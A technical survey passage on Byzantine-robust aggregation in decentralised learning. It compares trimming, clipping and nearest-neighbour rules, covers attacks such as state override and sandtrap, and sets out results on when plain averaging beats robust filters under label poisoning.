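A weighted average puts no limit on how far one neighbour can move a node. Suppose a node holds the value 2 and receives 1, 3, 4 and 490, the numbers from the earlier attack. With equal weights, its new value is 100.

Protocols that tolerate Byzantine nodes therefore replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of a minority of arbitrary inputs. Nodes may discard the most extreme values, cap how far any neighbour can move their model, or keep only the models closest to their own.

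### Trimming

In the local filtering rule of Sundaram and Gharesifard, a node removes the $F$ highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the $F$ lowest of those below. If there are fewer than $F$ values on one side, it removes all of them. It then averages the remaining values with its own and takes its gradient step. The node needs to know $F$, but nothing about the network beyond its own neighbours.

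With $F=1$, the node in the example drops 490 and 1, then averages 2, 3 and 4 to get 3. It drops the honest 1 too because the false value could have been at either end.

A more moderate lie can survive the filter. If the liar sends 3.5, the node drops 4 and 1 and averages 2, 3 and 3.5, which gives 2.83. But 3.5 is halfway between the honest values 3 and 4, so the node would have reached the same result by ignoring the liar and giving 3 and 4 extra weight. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the result can always be written as a weighted average of honest values if at most $F$ of a node's neighbours are adversarial and it has at least $2F+1$ neighbours. A surviving lie has either the node's own value or at least $F$ other received values above it. At most $F-1$ of those others can be lies, so at least one value above it is honest, and the same holds below. A liar can therefore change how much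 each honest value counts, but cannot pull the node outside the range of the honest values.

Real models have many parameters, and the usual extension, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, trims each parameter separately. Each parameter then stays within the range of honest values, but the model as a whole may not be a weighted average of honest models. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) cites a result that repeated exchanges cannot guarantee such an average with fewer than $(d+2)F+1$ nodes, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $F$ is the number of Byzantine nodes. For a model with a million parameters, tolerating one Byzantine node would take more than a million nodes. The paper requires only that the honest models move closer, on average, to the honest mean, so the number of nodes needed no longer depends on $d$.

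### Clipping

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, keep every message but limit its pull. Each node measures how far a neighbour's model is from its own and shortens any difference longer than a threshold $\tau_i$:

$$x_i^{k+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\Big(x_i^{k+1/2}+\mathrm{Clip}\big(x_j^{k+1/2}-x_i^{k+1/2},\,\tau_i\big)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Clip}(z,\tau)=\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big)z.$$

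Clipping shortens the difference without changing its direction. In the example, the differences from 2 are −1, +1, +2 and +488. A threshold of 2 reduces the last to +2, so the differences add up to 4. With equal weights of one fifth, the node moves by 0.8, to 2.8. The liar can move it by at most 0.4 per round, whatever it sends.

Clipping relies on the one model a node can trust, its own, so it can still work when most of the node's neighbours are Byzantine. He and colleagues tested this on a ring of five honest nodes whose data came from the same distribution. With two Byzantine neighbours attached to each honest node, the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attacks. When one honest node got a third Byzantine neighbour, those two methods always failed, but clipping still worked.

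### A threshold that depends on who is honest

If the threshold is too high, lies pass almost unchanged, and if it is too low, honest nodes barely learn from one another. He and colleagues choose it by balancing these two errors. Let $\delta_i$ be the total weight that node $i$ gives to Byzantine neighbours, and let $S_i$ be the weighted sum of squared distances to its honest neighbours:

$$S_i=\sum_{j\in H}W_{ij}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2.$$

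Byzantine neighbours can move the node by at most $\delta_i\tau_i$, and clipping removes at most $S_i/\tau_i$ from what the honest neighbours contribute. The sum of the squares of these two bounds is smallest when

$$\tau_i=\sqrt{S_i/\delta_i}.$$

In the example, $S_i$ is (1 + 1 + 4)/5 = 1.2 and $\delta_i$ is 0.2, so the threshold is about 2.45. If the fifth node were honest, $\delta_i$ would be zero and the threshold infinite, so node $i$ should take the plain average. A node can compute the threshold only if it knows which of its neighbours are lying, in which case it could ignore them. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that this breaks the basic assumption that nobody knows which nodes are Byzantine, and Gaucher and colleagues call the threshold an oracle.

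He and colleagues used other thresholds in their experiments, including a constant and an adaptive threshold. Each node computes the adaptive threshold from its closest neighbours only, leaving out as much weight as Byzantine nodes might hold. It performed well in all their tests, but their proof does not cover it. Constants are no safer in theory. Gaucher and colleagues point out that no fixed threshold can satisfy their definition of robustness.

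Gaucher and colleagues propose a threshold that a node can compute, and they support it with a proof. When all weights are equal, the node ranks its neighbours by distance and uses the distance of the $2F$-th farthest. At most $F$ of the $2F$ farthest neighbours are Byzantine, so at least $F$ honest neighbours are at least that far away. The Byzantine neighbours therefore cannot pull the node harder than those honest neighbours do. In the example, the distances are 488, 2, 1 and 1, and the second largest, 2, is the threshold used above. The node still needs to know $F$, but not which neighbours are Byzantine.

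### Keeping the nearest models

In nearest neighbour averaging, a node drops the $F$ models farthest from its own and averages the others with its own, much like the faster variant of minimum-diameter averaging described earlier. In the example, it drops 490 and averages 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the honest mean of 2.5. A remove-then-clip rule drops the farthest models and clips the rest.

According to He and colleagues, a node using UBAR, another of these methods, first selects the models closest to its own. It then keeps only those that perform at least as well as its own model on a sample of its data. He and colleagues object that this works only if all the nodes' data come from the same distribution, since a good model trained on other data may do badly on that sample.

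*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to know $F$. In its method, BALANCE, a node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close to the node's own in both direction and size. The node then mixes its own model with the average of the accepted ones in a fixed proportion. If the node in the example accepted values within a distance of 2 and gave its own value half the weight, it would accept 1, 3 and 4 and move to 2.33. The number of rejected models can change from round to round, so a node may reject none when nobody attacks, but it may also reject all of them if its own data are unusual.

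Fang and colleagues prove that the honest models end up near an optimum for strongly convex loss functions, and near a point where the gradient is zero for other smooth ones. They tested their method on five datasets and twelve networks against nine attacks, and report that it did better than existing methods. They also found that, even without an attack, older robust rules produced high error rates when nodes treated their own model like any other input.

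The next table compares the rules when the fifth value is an obvious lie, a subtle lie or an honest but unusual value. The clipping threshold is the second-largest distance.

| New value of the node holding 2 | Liar sends 490 | Liar sends 0.1 | Honest node sends 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mean, for comparison | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Plain average | 100 | 2.02 | 4 |
| Trimming | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Clipping | 2.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
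| Nearest neighbour averaging | 2.5 | 1.53 | 2.5 |

Nearest neighbour averaging does best against 490 and worst against 0.1. Because 0.1 is slightly closer to 2 than the honest 4 is, the node keeps the lie and drops the honest value. Testing with a crude attack can therefore make a selection rule look perfect. Gaucher and colleagues warn that nodes completely remove badly designed attacks, leaving ordinary training with no attacker, so they tune the size of each lie to the rule they are testing.

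### The price when nobody attacks

In the table's last column, every node is honest and only the plain average is right. Trimming gives 3 whether the fifth value is a lie of 490 or an honest 10, because in both cases the node discards it unread. The loss does not average out over the network. If the nodes holding 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are all connected to each other and trim with $F=1$, leaving out gradient steps, they settle on the wrong value:

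| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.75 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.44 | 3.06 |
| Limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Node 5 moves toward the others, but they do not use its value, so the average falls. With clipping at the second-largest distance, the same network settles at about 3.13. With nearest neighbour averaging, it settles at 2.5, the same value it would reach without node 5.

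He and colleagues measured this loss in training. They connected two groups of ten honest nodes by a single link, a layout known as a dumbbell, and gave one group images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. Even with no attackers, nodes that used the trimmed mean, the geometric median or UBAR reached only 50% accuracy. Neither group learned the other's digits, because the node at each end of the link discarded the one unusual model it received from the other side.

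Clipping did as well as plain averaging in this test. A clipped model still moves its receiver's model slightly in the right direction, and these small changes add up over many rounds. A second link alone did not help the other three methods. All three rose above 50% only when each node also averaged its incoming models in random pairs before filtering them.

The loss can occur even if both groups have the same kind of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, He and colleagues found that under both the trimmed mean and the geometric median, averaging the models within either group gave more than 80% accuracy, while averaging the models of all twenty nodes gave less than 30%. Each group had reached a good model, but the two models were too different to average well.

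### Measuring robustness

A general definition makes it possible to compare such rules. Allouah and colleagues introduced the usual one in 2023. Suppose a rule $R$ combines $n$ vectors, of which up to $F$ may be lies. It is $(F,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-F$ inputs,

$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2,$$

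where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the inputs in $S$. If $S$ is the honest set, the left side is the squared error and the sum on the right, with its factor $1/|S|$, is the variance of the honest inputs. The coefficient $\kappa$ limits the error relative to that variance. The condition must hold for every possible $S$ because the rule has to work whoever the liars are.

In the example, the honest values 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1.25. Trimming returned 3 instead of the honest mean of 2.5, so its squared error was 0.25, or 0.2 times the variance. Plain averaging has no finite $\kappa$, because a liar can make the error arbitrarily large without changing the honest variance. The trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all satisfy the definition for some $\kappa$.

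No rule can bring $\kappa$ down to zero if it must tolerate liars. Suppose $n-F$ inputs are 0 and the other $F$ are 1. If the ones are lies, the honest variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the ones may be honest and $F$ of the zeros may be lies, in which case the honest mean is $F/(n-F)$. The rule receives the same inputs and still returns 0. Dividing its squared error by the honest variance gives

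$$\kappa\ge\frac{F}{n-2F}.$$

With five inputs and one possible liar, $\kappa$ is at least one third. This lower bound grows without limit as the number of liars approaches half the number of inputs.

Gaucher and colleagues adapt the definition to sparse networks, where a node's neighbours may not be representative of the whole network. A node first takes the differences $z_j=x_j-x_i$ between its neighbours' models and its own, and then applies a rule $R$ that estimates the weighted sum of the honest ones. The error must satisfy

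$$\Big\lVert R-\sum_{j\in S}w_jz_j\Big\rVert^2\le c\,b\sum_{j\in S}w_j\lVert z_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $S$ can be any set of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most $b$, the most that liars may hold. The error is now relative to how far the honest neighbours are from the node itself, rather than from each other. This is a weaker requirement. If all of a node's honest neighbours agree on a value far from its own, a $\kappa$-robust rule must return exactly that value, whereas the adapted rule may move the node only part of the way towards it.

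Their practical clipping threshold achieves $c=2$, and they prove $c=4$ both for discarding the farthest neighbours and for the oracle threshold of He and colleagues. They reach the best possible coefficient, 1, with a different oracle threshold, but it is an open question whether a rule that nodes can compute can also reach it.

### The error that no rule can remove

Honest nodes' gradients differ because each node usually computes its gradient from a small random batch of its data, which adds noise, and because the data themselves differ from node to node.

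Attackers can disguise false models as normal variation among the honest ones. In an attack called "A little is enough", they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest models and send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation. The false models are all shifted in the same direction, so the bias builds up over many rounds. He et al. reduce the variation with momentum, where each node follows a running average of its recent gradients. This brings the honest models closer together, so attackers can't shift theirs as far without standing out.

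Momentum cannot remove the differences due to data. The usual measure of these is $G$, defined as the smallest number for which

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2\le G^2\quad\text{for every model }x.$$

Here $f_H$ is the average cost of the $h$ honest nodes, and $G$ is zero if they all have the same gradients. With $b$ Byzantine nodes among $n$, no algorithm can guarantee a final value of $\lVert\nabla f_H(x)\rVert^2$ below the order of

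$$\frac{b}{n}\,G^2.$$

A small example shows why. Each of ten nodes reports a cost $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, with $a=0$ for nine of them and $a=9$ for the tenth. If the tenth node is Byzantine, the honest optimum is 0. If one of the nine is Byzantine, the honest nodes hold eight zeros and a 9, so the optimum is 1. The messages are the same in both cases, so the protocol must give the same answer, which is at least 0.5 from the optimum in one of them. For these costs, the squared gradient equals the squared distance from the optimum, so in that case it is at least 0.25. In the second case, $G^2$ is 8 and $(b/n)G^2$ is 0.8, so this lower bound is about a third of $(b/n)G^2$. The same argument gives a lower bound of at least a quarter of $(b/n)G^2$ for any $n$ and $b$ with Byzantine nodes in the minority.

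More data or longer training would not help, because each honest node already has its exact loss function. If all nodes were known to be honest, plain averaging would reach the optimum at 0.9.

He and colleagues show that clipping with their oracle threshold matches this order of error in a fully connected network. In sparser networks, their bound on the error is larger by a factor of $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma = 1-\rho$ and $\rho$ is the disagreement factor of gossip averaging among the honest nodes alone. When the honest nodes are all connected to each other with equal weights, $\gamma$ is 1.

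### Attacks on self-centred clipping

In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) attacked ClippedGossip, which they call by its earlier name, self-centred clipping. Their attacker is a single Byzantine node that sees every message in the network.

In the state-override attack, it works out what the honest models will contribute to a neighbour's average, cancels that contribution and puts a target of its own choice in its place. The message it sends to node $i$ is

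$$\frac{x_{\text{target}}-\sum_{j\in H}W_{ij}x_j}{W_{ib}},$$

where $W_{ib}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to the attacker. For the node holding 2, the honest contribution is (2 + 1 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2. With a target of 100, the attacker sends (100 − 2)/0.2 = 490, exactly the lie in the example. Under plain averaging the attack succeeds in one round. Clipping limits each step, but the attacker can repeat the attack in every round, and the neighbours it has captured pass its model on to their own neighbours.

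The sandtrap attack isolates one victim by steering its average back to its current model. In the example, the victim's model is 2 and the attacker sends 0. The average of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2, so the victim learns nothing from its neighbours. Clipping at a distance of 2 does not help, because 0 is no farther from 2 than the honest 4 is. Trimming also leaves the victim at 2. An earlier paper by He and colleagues described a similar attack, called dissensus, which pushes all of the attacker's neighbours away from agreement at once.

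Raynal and colleagues ran both attacks on eight honest nodes that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the data split between them by digit. They tested two network layouts, a dumbbell and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined). The state-override attack's target was a model with every parameter set to zero, which performs no better than chance. The "ideal" threshold is the oracle, which they could compute because they knew which node was the attacker. The constant threshold is 1.

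| Accuracy after 300 epochs | No attack | State override | Sandtrap, victim | Sandtrap, other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal threshold | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus, constant threshold | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, ideal threshold | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell, constant threshold | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

The state-override attack captured every node within 150 epochs. It worked faster against the ideal threshold than against the constant one. The attack drives the honest models apart, which increases $S_i$ and therefore the threshold, so the filter accepts larger manipulations. Early in training, the threshold under attack was up to a thousand times its normal value.

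Raynal and colleagues state that their experiments meet all the assumptions of ClippedGossip, but they leave out a condition in its proof. The proof by He and colleagues that clipping brings honest nodes closer to their average applies only if no honest node gives Byzantine neighbours more than $\gamma^2/32$ of its weight. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, this limit is never more than about 3%. The attacker in the experiments had a fifth to a quarter of its neighbours' weight, so the attacks do not contradict the proof.

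The proof, however, holds only for a very small proportion of attackers. Even in a fully connected network, each node must spread its weight over more than 32 models for the proof to allow one attacker. He et al. give $\gamma=0.35$ with 10% attackers as an example where clipping is provably safe, but at that $\gamma$ the constant in their proof allows only 0.4%.

Gaucher and colleagues' practical threshold has a much wider guarantee, which covers any share of Byzantine nodes below a fifth in a fully connected network. The guarantee does not apply to the torus, which is too sparse. They tested the threshold on 26 honest nodes in two linked groups, where it withstood attacks that disrupted ClippedGossip and a rule that discards the farthest neighbours. The attacks included dissensus but not state override, and each training experiment used a single random seed.

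### Comparison with federated learning

Raynal and colleagues also claim that decentralised learning is always less robust than federated learning, partly because each user can have more influence on the models it is combined with. A server that combines updates from $n$ users gives each of them a share of $1/n$, whereas a node with four neighbours gives each neighbour a fifth or a quarter, however large the network is. Connecting every node to every other removes this difference, but the number of messages then grows with $n^2$ instead of $n$.

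An attacker can also do more in peer-to-peer learning than in federated learning. It can target a victim by sending different models to different nodes, whereas a federated server returns the same model to everyone. It also sees each neighbour's model separately, which the state-override attack requires, whereas a federated user sees only the combined result. Many protocols let nodes choose their neighbours, so an attacker could connect to every node and see all their models.

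To isolate the effect of sending different messages to different nodes, Raynal and colleagues compared a fully connected peer-to-peer network of nine nodes with a version that used a server. Both used plain averaging. In the peer-to-peer network, the attacker sent each node's own model back to it with a little noise added. In the server version, it sent the average of the honest nodes' models, also with a little noise. Accuracy was lower in the peer-to-peer network.

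That gap almost disappears once nodes filter what they receive. In an appendix, Raynal and colleagues repeated the test with the geometric median and with clipping. Accuracy in the fully connected network stayed above 75% and was extremely close to that of federated learning. This supports a narrower claim than theirs, which is that a sparse network is less robust than a server, but a fully connected network with robust aggregation can nearly match one. The analysis by He and colleagues also supports this, since the remaining error in a fully connected network is of the same order as that of the best methods with a server.

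Clipping is also vulnerable in systems with a server. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) reports attacks on centred clipping, the server-based version of the method. Without momentum, one attack reduced accuracy on a dataset of clothing images to 68.5%, compared with 90.8% under simple label flipping. With momentum, accuracy under the same attack was about 85%.

The comparison also assumes that the server is honest. Fang and colleagues point out that a server can change its users' models arbitrarily, so a Byzantine server could replace them all in a single round. The attacker in the clipping experiments needed up to 150 epochs to do the same.

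## Attackers who only corrupt their own data

The filters in the last section protect nodes against neighbours that may send anything, but many plausible attackers only corrupt their own data. The social media users who deliberately mark harmful posts as safe run the training software unchanged and falsify only their labels. A protocol that withstands Byzantine nodes also withstands these users, but it may be less accurate than plain averaging, depending on how much the honest nodes' data differ and which nodes are connected.

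### How far a false label can push

Softmax regression shows why false labels do limited harm. The classifier keeps one vector of parameters for each class and uses them to compute a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$. For an example with features $a$, such as the brightness of each pixel, and label $b$, the gradient for the parameters of class $k$ is

$$(p_k-\mathbf{1}[b=k])\,a,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b=k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image shows a 3, and the model gives probability 0.8 to 3 and 0.05 to 6. With the correct label, the gradient is $-0.2a$ for class 3 and $0.05a$ for class 6. If a poisoned node relabels the image as a 6, these become $0.8a$ and $-0.95a$. Training now pushes the model away from the right answer, but the false label has changed only the numbers in front of $a$, which always lie between −1 and 1. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean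 Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the gradient for one example is never longer than twice the length of $a$, whatever the label and the model.

A poisoned node also averages its neighbours' models as the protocol requires, so in each round it adds one limited step to a proper average. An attacker who could falsify the features could make $a$ arbitrarily long.

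Comparing two distances shows how much a poisoned node stands out. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and the average honest gradient over all models, and let $\xi$ be the largest such distance for an honest node. Like $G$ in the last section, $\xi$ measures heterogeneity, but it depends on the most unusual honest node instead of a typical one.

If all honest nodes have similar data, $\xi$ is small and a poisoned gradient is easy to spot. If every node holds a different digit, honest gradients differ about as much from each other as a poisoned one does from them. For nine honest nodes and ten digits, the bounds in the 2024 paper imply that $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$ if the poisoned node's images are about as bright as the others'. In the paper's experiments with this split, $A$ and $\xi$ were close.

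### Why averaging can beat a filter

Suppose ten nodes want to estimate the average of their labels. Nodes 1 to 9 are honest and hold the numbers 1 to 9, so their optimum is 5. Node 10 holds a 0, which it flips to 9. Each node has the cost $\tfrac12(x-a_i)^2$. Node 10's gradient differs from the honest average by 4, and so do the gradients of nodes 1 and 9, so $A$ and $\xi$ are both 4.

With plain averaging and shrinking step sizes, the network settles at (45 + 9)/10 = 5.4. The pattern of connections doesn't affect this value, because a doubly stochastic mixing matrix gives every node a tenth of the influence.

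A filter does worse here, and its error depends on the network. Suppose each node drops the highest and lowest of the models it holds, including its own, and averages the rest. If all ten nodes are connected to each other, the filter removes the 1 and one of the two 9s, and the network settles at 5.5.

Now put nodes 1 to 9 in a line, in order, and connect node 10 to all of them. This is called a fan graph. With very small steps, the filtered network settles at about 5.8, and the influence of each node on that value works out as follows:

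| Node | Averaging | Filter on the fan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 10% each | 0% |
| 2 and 8 | 10% each | 5% each |
| 3 and 7 | 10% each | 10% each |
| 4 and 6 | 10% each | 15% each |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 (poisoned) | 10% | 20% |

The filter doubles the poisoned node's influence. Nodes 1 to 4 drop node 10's model as too high, and nodes 7 to 9 drop it as too low, but nodes 5 and 6 keep it, and the other honest nodes learn from those two. By contrast, every node that receives a model from node 1 or node 9 discards it as extreme.

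### Global and local contamination

Peng and colleagues generalised this comparison in January 2026. Their result depends on the global and local shares of poisoned nodes from the first section, which they call the contamination rates $\delta$ and $\delta_{\max}$. On the fan, $\delta$ is a tenth. But the honest nodes at the ends of the line each combine only three models, one of them poisoned, so $\delta_{\max}$ is a third.

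In the proof for averaging, the network follows the average gradient of all its nodes. A fraction $\delta$ of those gradients are each wrong by at most $A$, so the average is wrong by at most $\delta A$, or 0.1 · 4 = 0.4 in the example. After enough rounds, the squared gradient of the honest cost is at most of order $\delta^2A^2$. The network's layout affects how quickly the models come together, but this effect fades as training continues.

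A filter works separately at each node, so its error depends on the worst neighbourhood. The 2026 paper proves this for majority-following rules, meaning rules that return exactly the honest model whenever more than half the models a node combines are honest and identical. These rules include the trimmed mean, FABA, which repeatedly removes the model farthest from the average, and IOS, a version of FABA that uses the network's mixing weights. Clipping is not one of them, because a dishonest model still moves the node's model slightly after being clipped.

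When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the errors compare as follows:

| Rule | Squared gradient that remains |
|---|---|
| Plain weighted averaging | Order $\delta^2\xi^2$ |
| Best majority-following rule | Order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ |

IOS achieves the second figure when the local contamination rate is low and the honest nodes are well connected to each other. The trimmed mean and FABA have an additional error because they give honest nodes unequal influence, as in the fan example.

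To show that no majority-following rule can guarantee less, Peng and colleagues construct a network of four honest nodes, all connected to each other, and four poisoned ones. Each honest node has two poisoned neighbours. In one case, the honest nodes' data all carry label 1 and the poisoned nodes' data carry label 2. In the other, two honest nodes have label 2 and all other nodes have label 1. In both cases, each honest node combines four models trained on label 1 and two trained on label 2, so it follows the majority and learns only label 1. In the second case, following the majority means ignoring half of the honest data.

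The same network shows that averaging isn't always the better choice. Half of its nodes are poisoned, but each honest node combines models of which only a third are poisoned, so $\delta$ is larger than $\delta_{\max}$. Averaging would give the poisoned nodes half the influence here, while the majority-following rule would find the honest optimum.

With a server, there is only one neighbourhood, so the two rates are equal. The 2024 paper proves that no rule that ignores the nodes' identities can then guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. Averaging matches this limit for any share of poisoned nodes, provided $A$ is at most of the order of $\xi$. The trimmed mean and FABA also match it when few nodes are poisoned, but their guarantees weaken as the poisoned share approaches a half for the trimmed mean and a third for FABA.

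This limit is consistent with the earlier one of order $(b/n)G^2$, which used a different measure of heterogeneity. In the earlier example with nine zeros and a 9, $\xi^2$ is 64 and $G^2$ is 8 when the 9 is honest. One node in ten is bad, so this limit's formula gives 0.64 and the earlier one gives 0.8.

### Experiments on three networks

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on ten nodes, one of which was poisoned. The nodes trained a softmax classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the neural network ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The poisoned node reversed the order of its labels on both datasets.

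Across the experiments, nodes had similar data, mildly different data, or entirely separate classes (one digit per node on MNIST and ten classes per node on CIFAR-100). With separate classes, no honest node has any examples of the poisoned node's classes, so no rule can learn those classes from correct labels. The rules differ in how well they preserve what the honest nodes have learned.

The three networks represent different problems for a filter:

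- **Two-castle graph:** The network is dense, and $\delta_{\max}$ is one ninth, barely above the global rate of one tenth.
- **Line:** The poisoned node stands between honest nodes, so they can reach the other side only through it.
- **Fan:** The poisoned node is connected to all nine honest nodes, which form a line of their own.

| Network | Similar data | Mildly different data | Separate classes |
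|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules near the attack-free result | FABA and IOS best | Averaging among the best |
| Line | All rules near the attack-free result | All rules lose accuracy | Averaging best |
| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS beat averaging | Robust rules start to lose accuracy | Averaging best |

On the line with separate classes, accuracy fell sharply for the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS and two other robust rules. If the poisoned node's neighbours reject its model, the two halves of the network can no longer learn from each other. With averaging, the poisoned node still passes on what it has learned from both sides, because it follows the protocol. The trimmed mean, FABA and IOS also lost much of their accuracy on the fan.

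The two-castle results are weaker evidence for the theory. On that graph, the formulas predict that the best majority-following rule has an error only 1.23 times that of averaging, compared with 11 times on the fan. The formulas also omit constant factors, which could easily outweigh such a small difference. In a further test on the two-castle graph, with a larger neural network and 200 classes of photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, averaging did worse than the robust rules when data were similar or mildly different. With separate classes, it came second, slightly behind the RFA rule. Averaging always ranked among the top three rules for separate classes when the researchers varied the number of poisoned nodes from one to three or the size of the network from 10 to 30 nodes.

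### Where the advantage changes hands

The 2024 experiments with a server show how the ranking changes as the data become more uneven. Ten nodes, one of them poisoned, trained a small neural network on MNIST. The researchers used a parameter $\beta$ to control how unevenly they divided the digits among the nodes, with smaller values concentrating each node's data in fewer digits. They also varied the probability that the poisoned node flipped each label. One of the rules they tested, LFighter, is designed specifically to defend against flipped labels. It groups similar gradients and discards the suspicious group.

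| $\beta$ | Labels flipped | Averaging | Clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

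When every label is flipped, averaging performs best only on the most uneven data. At $\beta=0.1$, it is 11 percentage points behind FABA and LFighter, so uneven data alone do not make averaging the right choice. Averaging does better when the attack is weaker.

The last row, in which nobody attacks, shows how much accuracy the filters lose by discarding honest updates. The trimmed mean reaches only 80.1% in that row, and the attack lowers its accuracy by another 7.5 points. Averaging loses more to the attack, 9.5 points, but starts from 94.6%.

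Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between honest nodes. A designer can't measure either quantity directly, because that requires knowing which nodes are honest.

### When the data are entirely invented

Averaging has an advantage because $A$ is limited. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) remove that limit by letting poisoned nodes invent their whole datasets, including the features. They conclude that defending against Byzantine nodes is not excessive in this setting.

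Their analysis concerns learning with a server, where $f$ of $n$ nodes are bad. They measure how far the honest nodes' average loss ends up above its minimum. Let $\mu$ describe how steeply the loss rises away from that minimum. No algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

when $f$ nodes have poisoned data. The proof uses two cases that look the same, like the earlier example of nine zeros and a 9. That argument needs no false messages, since each node only has to report a gradient computed from the data it claims to hold.

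Farhadkhani and colleagues then prove that momentum combined with a trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order when the $f$ nodes are fully Byzantine. A designer who expects only poisoned data could therefore improve the final error by at most a constant factor. The number of training rounds needed also matches, except for a factor that depends on the shape of the loss function, which they conjecture is unavoidable.

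This is consistent with the results on false labels, because Farhadkhani and colleagues compare the best guarantees against attackers who can disturb training without limit, while the case for averaging depends on knowing that the disturbance is small.

The same paper also considers honest nodes that have some corrupted data. If $b$ of the $m$ data points on every node are corrupted, this adds an error of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much gradients vary between data points on the same node. Suppose ten nodes hold 100 data points each and an attacker can corrupt 100 points in total. Corrupting all the data on one node causes an error of order $0.1\,G^2/\mu$, while corrupting ten points on every node causes one of order $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$. The concentrated attack is worse when data differ more between nodes than within them.

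### Performance on new data

Byzantine nodes can still do more harm than poisoned ones to a model's performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* derives this difference in generalisation error, mentioned in the first section, from uniform stability. A training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-stable if changing a single honest data point changes the trained model's expected loss on any example by at most $\varepsilon$. The generalisation error is then also at most $\varepsilon$, because a model that barely depends on any one data point cannot have memorised it.

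The analysis uses a server with a filter called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ gradients that are most consistent with each other. For convex losses, bad nodes increase $\varepsilon$ by the following orders, leaving out a common factor that grows with the number of steps:

| Share of bad nodes | Data poisoning | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Below a third | $f/(n-f)$ | At most $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ |
| From a third to just under half | $f/(n-f)$ | At least $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ |

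Poisoned data alone can make the filter unstable. Suppose three nodes, one of them poisoned, have gradients 0, −1 and 0.99. The filter averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99. If one of the first node's ten data points changes so that its gradient becomes −0.1, the closest pair is −0.1 and −1, and the model moves in the opposite direction. But the filter can replace at most $f$ of the $n-f$ gradients it averages, and each must be the gradient of some real or invented data. If the loss function limits the length of gradients, the change in the average is therefore limited too.

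A Byzantine node can exceed that limit. In the paper's main construction, the gradient of each data point is a fixed number between −1 and 1. Suppose there are 15 nodes, of which five are Byzantine, five are honest with gradient 1, and five are honest with gradient −1. The honest average is 0. The Byzantine nodes all send 2, which no data could produce. The ten most consistent values are then the 2s and the 1s, so the filter returns their average, 1.5, and discards half of the honest nodes. After 100 steps of size 0.01, the model has moved to −1.5.

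Byzantine nodes can also react to the messages they see. Suppose ten honest nodes have 100 data points each, and one of these 1,000 points changes from 1 to 0. The Byzantine nodes detect the slightly different message and send an enormous number instead of 2. The filter rejects that number and averages the ten honest gradients, so the model ends at 0.001. Changing one honest data point has moved the final model by about 1.5. With poisoned data, the same change could move the model by at most about 1, because the poisoned nodes must choose their data before training and cannot react.

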